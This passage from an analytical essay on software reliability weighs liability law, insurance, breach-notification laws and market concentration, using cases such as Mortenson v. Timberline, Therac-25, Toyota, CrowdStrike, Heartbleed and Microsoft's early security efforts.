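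Negligence law can avoid this problem. A customer who sues for negligence must show that the maker took less care than a reasonable maker would have, and that this caused the harm. A maker that meets the standard pays nothing, so users bear the remaining losses and have a reason to be careful too. But this works only if a court can determine what reasonable care is. Under strict product liability, a court doesn't have to decide that, because the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was.

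Strict liability might help software customers less than its name suggests. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that a 1998 guide American judges often follow uses a test closer to negligence for faults in a product's design. A factory can turn out one bad brake among thousands of good ones, but every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so a court could well treat them as design faults.

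### How software escaped

In December 1993 the construction company Mortenson used a program called Precision Bid Analysis to price its bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program showed the same error message 19 times that day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract, and then found it had bid about $1.95 million less than it intended. It sued Timberline, the program's maker.

Mortenson had better evidence than most customers ever get. An internal memo that emerged during the lawsuit showed that Timberline had known about a defect in May 1993, two months before Mortenson ordered its copies, but had judged it minor because it appeared only under four unusual conditions. Timberline's lead programmer acknowledged that these conditions could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

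Mortenson still lost, because a majority of the Supreme Court of Washington enforced a licence that limited Timberline's liability to the fee for the program (*MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*, 2000). Timberline had printed the licence on the diskette pouches and inside the manuals, but Mortenson said it never saw it. The majority held that Mortenson had accepted the licence by using the program, and that such a limit was fair between businesses, especially for an innovative product like software. A dissenting judge thought the contract was complete when Timberline's dealer signed the purchase order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it. The trial judge had remarked that the ruling might have gone the other way in 1985. By the late 1990s the whole industry used such licences, and the majority counted this custom in Timberline's favour.

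Customers who sue for negligence to avoid the licence usually face the economic loss rule, under which someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property, can recover only what the contract allows. The law firm Miller Nash, in *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts*, says that under the old position the contract governed "if nothing broke and no one bled". The case it discusses involved an engineering firm, and in it Washington's court retreated from the rule.

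That case also shows that a contract can put a price on liability. The engineering firm's estimated fee was $33,150, and it had offered to drop the limit on its liability for another $1,650, or 5 per cent more. People who click "accept" on a standard software licence don't get that choice.

Disclaimers like Timberline's also protected makers of physical goods until courts began to reject them in the mid-twentieth century. According to Hyperdimensional, software kept its protection because it is hard to prove that an intangible product caused a physical injury, and because lawyers have struggled to define the standard of care a programmer owes. Most losses are also too small to be worth a lawsuit. Hoare cited a US Department of Commerce report that put the cost of programming errors at tens of billions of dollars a year, most of which fell on users in small, frequent losses.

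### When people were hurt

A software licence protects the maker much less when its program injures someone, particularly a patient or passenger who never agreed to the licence. Liability should therefore be strongest in these cases.

The best-known example involves the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Earlier models had hardware locks that blocked the beam unless the machine was set up correctly, but the Therac-25 left much of this checking to software. If an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, the program could miss part of the correction and fire the beam at full strength.

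The first injured patient sued in late 1985, and four of the six overdoses happened after that. The company settled the lawsuits out of court. It added independent hardware locks in 1987, after regulators in the United States and Canada demanded changes. The lawsuits may have added to the pressure, but the order of events suggests the regulators mattered more.

The case against Toyota came closer to the expensive lawsuit that Hoare said had never happened. In 2007 a Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in Oklahoma, injuring the driver and killing her passenger. At the trial in October 2013, an expert who had studied Toyota's code testified that a small memory error could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safeguards might not catch the failure. Toyota denied that software was to blame, and NASA engineers had earlier found no electronic fault that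 would explain such accelerations. The jury awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages, and soon began negotiating over several hundred similar claims.

It is hard to show that the verdict made cars safer. During the recalls and government investigations of 2009 and 2010, well before the trial, Toyota started to fit a system that cuts engine power when the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Those investigations also make it difficult to separate the effect of lawsuits from that of regulators and bad publicity.

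### Small aircraft after 1994

A better test needs a legal change that affected some products but not similar ones. The US Congress made such a change in 1994, when the General Aviation Revitalization Act stopped people from suing the makers of small aircraft over any aircraft more than 18 years old. Until then, makers could be sued over every aircraft they had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Their annual sales had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994.

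Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. The exempted aircraft were at least 18 years old, so the law couldn't change how carefully the makers had designed and built them. Any change in accidents had to come mainly from owners and pilots, who could no longer sue the maker after a crash.

The law reduced the chance of an accident by about 11 per cent. The fall was almost the same for aircraft that turned 18 after 1994 as for those already that old, whose manufacturers stopped being liable as soon as the law passed. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no fall, which makes it less likely that something else about old aircraft explains the result. After the law passed, owners retired old aircraft sooner and flew less at night, and pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

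The details are less certain. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell. These made up 12 per cent of the total, so they would have had to disappear almost completely to account for the overall fall. Helland and Tabarrok thought so large a drop in minor accidents was implausible. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post about the published paper, Tabarrok says that accidents fell by 13.6 per cent overall and that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also fell.

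This result shows that users take more care when they bear the loss and can do something about it. A pilot can decide not to fly at night. Mortenson could have paid attention to 19 error messages, but it couldn't have repaired Timberline's program. Because the study deliberately held makers' work constant, it provides little evidence about how liability affects them, though the result is sometimes read as evidence against liability.

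The aircraft industry also shows that liability can discourage companies from making products. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft, at least partly because of lawsuits, and started again soon after the law passed. Hyperdimensional argues that software grew so fast partly because its makers never faced the same threat. If so, customers got more programs in return for bearing the losses from bad ones.

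### Laws that make companies admit a breach

Data breach notification laws require an organisation that loses people's personal data to tell them. Some also let the victims sue. California brought in the first US law of this kind in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Supporters hoped that the cost of letters, lawsuits and lost customers would push companies to protect data better.

States passed data breach disclosure laws at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used this to compare changes in reported identity theft in states that had just adopted a law with changes over the same half-year in states that had not. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent.

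The estimated fall was only 2 per cent in an early version of the work, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, and 5.7 per cent in a later manuscript by Romanosky and colleagues, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. In the later manuscript, an effect appeared a year after adoption but not at six or 18 months, and stricter laws did no better than lenient ones.

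It isn't clear that better security at companies caused the fall. People who receive a letter about a breach can cancel their cards or freeze their credit, and the study can't separate the effect of these precautions from that of better security. Many people do nothing, though. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered. The size of the effect is also puzzling. The study used reports of all identity theft, and company breaches cause at most about 35 per cent of the cases whose source is known. If that share holds for all cases, the laws would have had to prevent about 17 per cent of thefts from breaches to reduce the total by 6.1 per cent.

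Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws work. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in the misuse of stolen data. But the laws also make companies disclose breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the recorded number could stay the same even if fewer breaches occurred.

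*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimates the effects of different parts of the laws separately. Rules that made companies notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 per cent, whereas basic notification and a right to sue reduced them by 3 to 5 per cent. Kesari suggests that lawsuits do little because victims struggle to prove that a particular breach harmed them.

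Companies may also lose less from a breach than lawmakers assumed. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million after thieves stole the details of over 47 million cards, but a year later its quarterly profit was up 47 per cent. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, studied Home Depot, which lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. They compared 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, a rival chain, to 114 stores farther away, reasoning that angry customers could switch only if they had a rival nearby. They found no difference in sales. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a 15 per cent fall, but their estimate for customer visits makes a fall in visits of much more than 5 per cent unlikely.

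All these studies are limited as evidence about software because the laws put pressure on the company that held the data, which may have bought the faulty program from someone else. Kesari cites the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who think data security law fails because it focuses on the targets of attacks and neglects the companies that write vulnerable software.

### The CrowdStrike outage

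The immediate damage from CrowdStrike's flawed file was to its customers' business. It cost them a great deal of money, but software makers usually escape liability for this kind of loss. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at more than $500 million, and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that sum, and that Delta had made things worse by recovering more slowly than other airlines.

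In May 2025 a judge allowed most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, which means failing to take even slight care. This claim matters because courts often refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the mistake if it had tried the file on a single computer first. The ruling let Delta try to prove this, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike had to pay.

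Other losses went to customers' insurers. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven of United's insurers paid for its losses from the outage, and that United is suing an eighth for its $5 million share. A cyber insurer answers that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The US government investigated Delta over the disruption but has now closed the inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

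### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union regulates software makers directly through its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024 and covers most software and connected devices sold there. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The most serious violations carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

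The Act gives makers a financial reason to be careful, but the fines don't compensate customers. Its focus is security, so it would give little help to a hotel whose program miscalculates a discount. Kesari's results offer some support for the approach, since reporting to a regulator worked better than a right to sue, though in his study the companies reporting were those that had lost data. It is too early to measure the Act's effect, because its main duties begin three years after it became law. Measuring it will also be difficult because companies usually sell the same program everywhere, so customers outside Europe will benefit too and won't make a good comparison group.

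### Failed or hardly tried?

Software became more reliable during decades when its makers seldom paid for the losses it caused, so liability can't explain much of the improvement. But this doesn't show that liability fails, because it was hardly tried for ordinary financial losses. Timberline, for example, won because of a clause in its licence, and no court ever decided whether it had been careful enough.

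Liability was slow where it was tried. The final ruling in Mortenson's case came more than six years after its bid, and the Toyota verdict came six years after the crash. General changes in the law seem to work faster. Helland and Tabarrok's tests date the change in aircraft accidents to 1994, the year the law passed, and Romanosky and colleagues found an effect of breach laws within about a year. Neither result measures how carefully anyone wrote software, so how long liability takes to affect software makers is unknown.

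Hoare's objection about the state-of-the-art defence would still apply if courts stopped enforcing disclaimers, and under a negligence rule he was probably close to right. Such a rule gives careless makers a reason to catch up with common practice, but gives the best ones little reason to go further. It would not have made anyone prove their software correct in 1980, when almost nobody did, though it could have made Timberline warn its customers about a defect it already knew of. By 2024 many companies released updates in stages, so CrowdStrike would have struggled to argue that sending an untested file to every customer at once was the state of the art. A revised EU directive, which extends strict liability to software sold from 9 December 2026, may cover some failures that a negligence rule would excuse.

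## The case for insurance

A court may take years to make a careless company pay for a mistake, if it ever does, but an insurer can charge the company every year, before anything has gone wrong. Supporters of insurance argue that an insurer that pays for failures will learn what prevents them and charge careless customers more.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in an article for the Cato Institute that insurers can sometimes regulate risky behaviour better than governments, because insurers have better information and face competition. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its prices and take customers from its rivals. Once it has sold a policy, it also keeps whatever it saves by preventing losses. Customers know which precautions they have taken, but often don't know what those precautions are worth until an insurer puts a price on them.

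### How an insurer could reduce risk

Underwriting means deciding whom to insure, on what terms and at what price, known as the premium. Suppose a hotel has a 2 per cent chance of losing $100,000 to hackers this year, an expected loss of $2,000. The premium must be higher than that to cover the insurer's costs and profit as well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 per cent of their premiums in claims, a share known as the loss ratio. At a loss ratio of 50 per cent, the hotel's premium would be $4,000.

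Stricter login checks would cost the hotel $600 a year and halve its risk. If the insurer can verify the checks, it can cut the premium from $4,000 to $2,000, and the hotel gains $1,400 after paying for them. If the insurer can't verify them and charges $4,000 regardless, a fully insured hotel loses $600 by adding them. Without insurance, it would have had a reason to add them. This is moral hazard again, and insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh it.

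Trout, who works for an AI insurance firm, has collected cases in which insurance reduced risk and others in which it increased it. He cites strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful, but also a US study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount became 30 per cent safer.

Insurers also depend on their customers not all having losses at once. An insurer with 10,000 such hotels expects about 200 claims a year and will rarely see more than 240. If all the hotels use the same booking program, and the whole risk comes from one vulnerability in it, the average cost is still $20 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other, against premiums of $40 million a year. Losses that strike many customers together are called correlated losses.

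### Steam boilers

In the 1850s a boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Hartford businessmen founded the company in 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed over 1,800 people. They planned to combine better standards and regular inspections with insurance that would encourage owners to accept the inspections (Carrier Management, 2023).

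In January 1871 the inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). But explosions did not become less frequent at first. The company's records, quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. That is about one explosion every two days, nearly double the frequency of the 1850s.

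Industry was using many more boilers by then, so each one may have become safer, and the later count may also have been more complete. Comparing explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers would help show whether insurance made them safer, but these totals don't separate the two groups. In the early twentieth century, states began to regulate boilers and engineers agreed on a national code for building them, so later improvements weren't all due to the insurer. Without a measured effect, there is no time lag to calculate from the boiler precedent.

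### Watching patients under anaesthetic

Anaesthesia has better figures. In the mid-1980s, the Harvard medical community owned the insurer that covered Harvard's teaching hospitals. According to PSQH's *Letter To The Editor*, written by someone who was there, the insurer's director of loss prevention asked the heads of anaesthesia to deal with the causes of their claims. At the time, insurers and doctors' organisations mostly fought claims in court and lobbied for limits on payouts.

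*Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) sets out the mandatory minimum rules that Harvard's anesthesia department devised for its nine hospitals, and gives rising insurance premiums as one reason for them. The department based the rules partly on 13 years of losses, according to *Risk Manager Notes Improvement in Anesthesia Losses*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

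By the end of the decade, the Harvard insurer had recorded no major accidents during surgery in about 280,000 anaesthetics given since August 1985. It cut anaesthetists' premiums by 33 per cent for 1989. APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* also reports that a second insurer received 27 claims for major injuries from lack of oxygen in the 18 months to the end of 1986, and none in 1988.

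The Harvard figure shows that accidents were rare after 1985, but we can't tell how much they had fallen without a comparable figure for earlier years. Even at a rate of one accident in 100,000 anaesthetics, there would be a 6 per cent chance of seeing none. The second insurer's fall from 27 claims to none is much too large to be luck, but insurance may not have caused it. Hospitals were also adopting new devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (Wood, 1986) reports that claims against anaesthetists were already rising more slowly than claims against doctors in general between 1979 and 1985, before Harvard's rules could have had much effect.

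Discounts may not have been essential. An Alabama insurer took 20 per cent off the premium of anaesthetists who agreed to use the new devices. APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* reports that a Colorado insurer issued guidelines without making them mandatory or offering a discount, and that claims fell there too.

The LSU Law Center thinks the causes of the fall in malpractice awards are impossible to separate, and it found no reliable statistics to prove that deaths and injuries had fallen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall in deaths from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. If those figures are right, insurers probably helped mainly by collecting evidence about what went wrong and taking it to the doctors who could fix the problems. At Harvard, good results came in 1988 and 1989, about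 three or four years after the first rules in 1985.

### The hopes for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of California's 2002 breach notification law. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, explain that insurers began to cover the lawsuits that followed. They cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which found that a breached company spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, compared with $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 on notifying people.

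In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped companies would improve their security to qualify for cheaper cover, just as building owners install sprinklers to get fire insurance. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked. They could also revise their terms every year, whereas a regulation might take many years to pass.

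The market did grow, but most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Although they asked dozens of questions about security, the answers usually had little effect on the price, so a hotel that tightened its login checks would have paid about the same premium as one that didn't.

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of claims for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers had not predicted the surge, and they raised premiums sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as evidence that insurers understood little about the risk.

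Trout judges cyber insurers more favourably. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 per cent. He blames the high losses of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic, when companies sent staff to work from home before their security was ready. But if the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't explain all of it. Trout also accepts that good pricing for the whole market is little evidence that insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones.

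### Why insurers learned so little

Schwarcz and Wolff blame poor data first. Companies kept many attacks secret, and insurers had a reason not to collect detailed reports on the rest, because people suing their customers might obtain the reports. In a reply to them, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) agrees that this problem is real and says that insurers sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company. This protects the company in court, but the company may never learn how the attackers got in.

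Attackers also change their methods when their targets improve their defences, so a cyber insurer's old claims may be of little use in predicting next year's attacks. A boiler inspector's old records stay useful because a cracked plate is as dangerous this year as it was last year.

Inspecting a large company is expensive because it runs many different programs on many machines. A questionnaire is cheaper, but a company can mislead the insurer with true answers. For example, it can say that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password, even if some old accounts don't have it. An insurer that pays for proper inspections may also lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't.

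The last difficulty is that losses are correlated, because companies everywhere rely on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. Many insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some of the largest risks, such as attacks by foreign states. This protects insurers, but it also removes much of their reason to prevent those attacks. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1 to 10 per cent of all cyber losses.

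Better pricing seems possible. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that adding details about an individual organisation to data on its industry and revenue substantially improved predictions of cyber incidents. But a detail can predict attacks without causing them, so an insurer could use it to charge risky customers more and still not know how to make them safer.

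### Did insured companies have fewer incidents?

Insurers did spread some precautions after the ransomware losses. According to Trout, they came to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. Some also began scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. Trout and colleagues think that requiring multi-factor authentication earlier could have limited the ransomware surge, which is plausible but speculative.

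Loss ratios have since returned to their earlier level, but this is only weak evidence that the requirements worked, because an insurer that doubles its premiums halves its loss ratio even if attackers succeed just as often.

Studies of cyber incidents have found only correlations with insurance. Forrester's *The State Of Cyber Insurance, 2023* reports that organisations with cyber insurance had fewer breaches. Insurance may have helped, but careful organisations may also be more likely to buy it, and insurers can turn away the riskiest applicants.

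Marsh McLennan, which sells insurance, compared companies' answers about 12 kinds of precaution with their later claims. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Rehearsing may help staff stop an attack before it does much damage, but it doesn't keep attackers out, so part of the difference could be because companies that rehearse are also careful in other ways. The study also didn't test whether an insurer's demand for a precaution made companies safer.

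Insurers could run a better test with records they already hold. Policies come up for renewal at different times of year, so when an insurer introduces a new requirement, some customers must meet it months before others. The insurer could compare the two groups' incidents over those months. In Insurance Times' *Combining application and claims data can help insurers*, a RAND researcher urges insurers to at least match application answers to claims to learn which precautions matter.

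The Geneva Association (2026), the insurance industry's own think tank, calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way to improve security. Competition may also undo some of the progress, because insurers have less power to insist on precautions when they are cutting prices to win customers. *Top 3 Cyber Insurance Incident Claims* (Alger, 2026) reports that US cyber premiums recently fell to $9.14 billion while claims rose by 40 per cent.

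Insurers took almost two decades after California's law to agree on requiring multi-factor authentication. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never built a reliable way to verify customers' precautions. Nobody has isolated an effect of insurance on the number of incidents, so it is unknown how much longer any such effect would take.

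### Insuring the users of software

Most cyber insurance covers companies that use software, so any pressure it puts on software makers is indirect. For example, an insurer can require a hotel to turn on login checks, but the hotel can't repair a booking program that another company wrote.

Ben-Shahar and Logue see the same problem with ordinary products. A health insurer pays when a faulty product injures a customer, but rarely knows which products its customers own. The manufacturer's liability insurer examines how the company designs and inspects its products, because it must pay if they hurt someone. Ben-Shahar and Logue therefore think insurance strengthens the case for strict liability.

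Software makers buy liability insurance too, but licences like Timberline's leave their insurers with little to pay and therefore little reason to study the code. Early estimates of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion. An insurer that has paid a customer can often sue whoever caused the loss, but the licence limits its claim just as it would have limited the customer's.

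In principle, insurers could still influence software makers through the makers' customers. An insurer covering thousands of hotels that use the same booking program would gain far more from a safer version than any one hotel would. It could charge hotels less for choosing a safer program, which would give makers a reason to compete on security. But insurers that set premiums by revenue and industry don't offer that discount.

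## The case for market concentration and pressure from buyers

A hotel that dislikes its booking program can buy a different one, which puts more direct pressure on the maker than the hotel's insurer can. Some people therefore credit competition for reliable software. Others credit market concentration, because the few very large companies that supply nearly everyone can afford repairs that smaller ones would put off.

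### What a large maker can afford

Repairing a defect costs about the same however many people use the program. Suppose a defect leads one customer in 1,000 to call the maker each year, each call costs the maker $20, and the repair costs $50,000. With 100,000 customers, the maker spends $2,000 a year on these calls and leaves the defect alone. With 100 million customers, it spends $2 million a year and would save money by repairing the defect.

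Microsoft's size also let it collect crash reports from a billion computers, impose requirements on the companies that wrote drivers, and send the same fix to everyone. Users of a popular component also help make it more reliable, because together they run it under conditions its programmers never thought of.

But this calculation includes only the costs the maker pays. If the defect also costs each affected customer $1,000 in lost work, the maker has a reason to count that loss only if customers might switch to a competitor, which a monopolist's customers can't do.

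### One flaw on every computer

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against concentration. It compared Windows' 94 per cent share of the US consumer market in 2002 to a monoculture, a region where every farmer plants the same crop. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, spreads fast in a monoculture because nearly every computer it reaches runs the same software. Spare computers give no protection if they have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to prevent any operating system from running on more than half the computers in a critical industry.

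Suppose one system runs everywhere and has a 10 per cent chance each year of being hit by a worm that disables every copy. Now replace half the copies with a second system that has the same chance, independently of the first. On average, worms still disable 10 per cent of computers a year. The chance that both systems go down in the same year is only 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does rises to 19 per cent. Diversity makes a total shutdown less likely without making either system more reliable. This matters most to hospitals, power companies and the others that the CrowdStrike outage stopped on the same morning.

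The trade association that published *CyberInsecurity* had opposed Microsoft in the antitrust cases, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report came out. In 2006, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, Microsoft announced a form of artificial diversity for Windows Vista that scrambles where parts of the system sit in memory, so an attack that works on one computer may fail on the next. Buying from several companies can give less diversity than it seems to. *The Attack of the Clones*, which tracked repairs to 1,593 vulnerabilities on 8.4 million computers, found that code shared between programs creates extra openings for attackers.

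A large maker's power to fix everyone's copy is also limited, because many users don't install patches promptly. The Slammer worm of January 2003 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, and WannaCry used one it had patched two months earlier. Geer and colleagues counted a new mandatory patch about every six days in 2003, more than most users could keep up with. CRN's *Regular Patch Schedules "Two-Edged Sword"* reports that so many companies objected to automatically receiving a major 2004 security update for Windows XP that Microsoft let them block it for eight months. These buyers were slowing repairs, though they had some reason to, since patches often introduce new defects.

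### Does rivalry speed up repairs?

*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) studied flaws that affected several companies' products. Each company has to release its own patch, and two pressures may lead it to do so sooner. Customers can see that a rival has already fixed the same flaw, and attackers can learn from any company's patch, rival or not, where to look in the other companies' products.

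An earlier version of *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) estimated that competition brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, and the threat of disclosure by 24 days. The final version also found both effects, by comparing flaws that many vendors shared with flaws that few did. Flaws shared by many vendors may also get more publicity, which could account for part of the difference.

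The 2005 version also supports the case for size. A product with 10 per cent higher sales got its patch about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship holds for larger differences, a product with double the sales would get its patch about 18 days sooner.

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, reached a different conclusion about rivals. In Jo's model, n companies give away web browsers and earn an amount a from each user. A share B of users never switches, and the rest choose browsers in proportion to their security. If φ measures how expensive security is, each company provides a level of security

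s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

A browser monopolist provides no security, because everyone needs a browser and security wins it no new users. Security is highest with two companies. With eight it is a third lower, because each company shares the users who switch with more rivals and so gains less from an improvement. Loyalty lowers security even more: if four-fifths of users never switch, every company provides less than half the security it would if all users were willing to switch.

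Jo tested the model on 586 browser vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016, which took 100 days to patch on average. Patches came about five days sooner with each fewer competitor. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018. But all browser makers face the same number of rivals at any one time, so the study is comparing different years, and other things changed between them. Three-quarters of the vulnerabilities were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result may mostly reflect changes in how quickly Microsoft patched.

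Jo also found that the advantage of having fewer rivals shrinks once one company dominates. The estimates imply that a browser maker with over 40 per cent of users patches about as fast as the others when there are seven companies in the market, but takes about twice as long when there are four. This result was statistically significant in only one of the two kinds of model Jo tried.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Jo's market always had at least four browsers, so the data can't show what happens when a monopolist gets its first rival, which is where the model predicts the largest gain. Mozilla and Google also patched their browsers roughly 25 to 30 days sooner than Microsoft did. Both studies measure only how fast vendors fix reported defects, so neither shows that competition leads companies to write software with fewer defects.

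Rivals can also put pressure on each other directly. Google's Project Zero looks for flaws in other companies' software and publishes them after 90 days if the maker has not released a patch. Jo found that vendors patched about 50 days sooner when the flaw became public on schedule. Some of that gap may arise because patches prompt disclosure, since the programmes that find these flaws often publish the details once a patch is out. Vendors can move faster than the average. Dark Reading's *Overcome The Microsoft Mindset* reports that Google and Mozilla took less than two days to repair flaws exposed at a public hacking contest.

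### Heartbleed

Wide use should improve a shared component if users trigger its defects and somebody repairs them. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that had gone undetected and unrepaired for two years.

OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message to return. The request included the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 64,000, and get back that byte followed by nearly 64,000 bytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys.

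Ordinary programs state the true length, so years of normal use by millions of people never exposed the mistake. Attacks didn't crash the server, so they produced no crash reports either. To find the mistake, someone had to read the code or test it with false lengths.

Large companies depended on OpenSSL, but few of them paid anyone to maintain it. KCUR (2014) reports that the project received $2,000 for upkeep in 2013. Its other income, less than $1 million a year, came from work for particular companies. Only one person worked on it full time. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, told Communications of the ACM that publishing code doesn't help if nobody has the time or motivation to look at it.

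Microsoft saves money when it fixes Windows. OpenSSL had a dominant position but no owner who gained much from repairing it. A company that improves OpenSSL bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, including its competitors, so each user can reasonably hope that another will do the work.

Public embarrassment changed this quickly. Within weeks, 19 companies had pledged almost $4 million for important open-source projects, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed?*. By March 2015 OpenSSL had four full-time staff, and Marquess told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that this was one reason so many fixes were coming out. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) treats such a rise in reported vulnerabilities as a sign of improvement, because people have to find flaws before they can fix them. Still, OpenSSL's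 25-year-old memory error survived the extra attention.

### What Microsoft knew in 1989

Microsoft owned its code and had the money to improve it, but it also waited for a public failure. In June 1989 Chris Mason, who managed programmers there, sent colleagues a memo on "zero-defects code". Digital Seams' *Zero-defects code* reproduces the memo. Several versions of Word were very late because they contained far more bugs than anyone expected.

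Mason blamed the company's methods and rewards. A programmer who finished a feature quickly and did little testing could mark it as done and start another. Six months later he would be fixing code he barely remembered. A careful colleague produced fewer features and got less new work, which Mason called the reverse of the ideal. He wrote that "the hardest part is to decide that you want to write perfect code," and he recommended code reviews, writing tests before debugging began, and keeping the product nearly ready to ship every day.

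Microsoft also had people working on security before the crisis. By January 2000, according to *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000), a central team was offering product groups training, tools and testing. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told DevX that this team had helped with reviews throughout Windows XP's development, and that the need to do more became apparent only towards the end of 2001.

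### The worms and the memo

The worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server program, IIS, in July and September 2001. About a week after Nimda appeared, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to investigate alternatives to IIS immediately. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001), the firm reasoned that rival programs had flaws too, but patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly", and installing them made it more expensive to run.

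*Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) describes how Microsoft's Windows division reviewed its security tools and held conference calls with key customers over the next two weeks. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) said that users had been complaining loudly for quite some time and was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing them.

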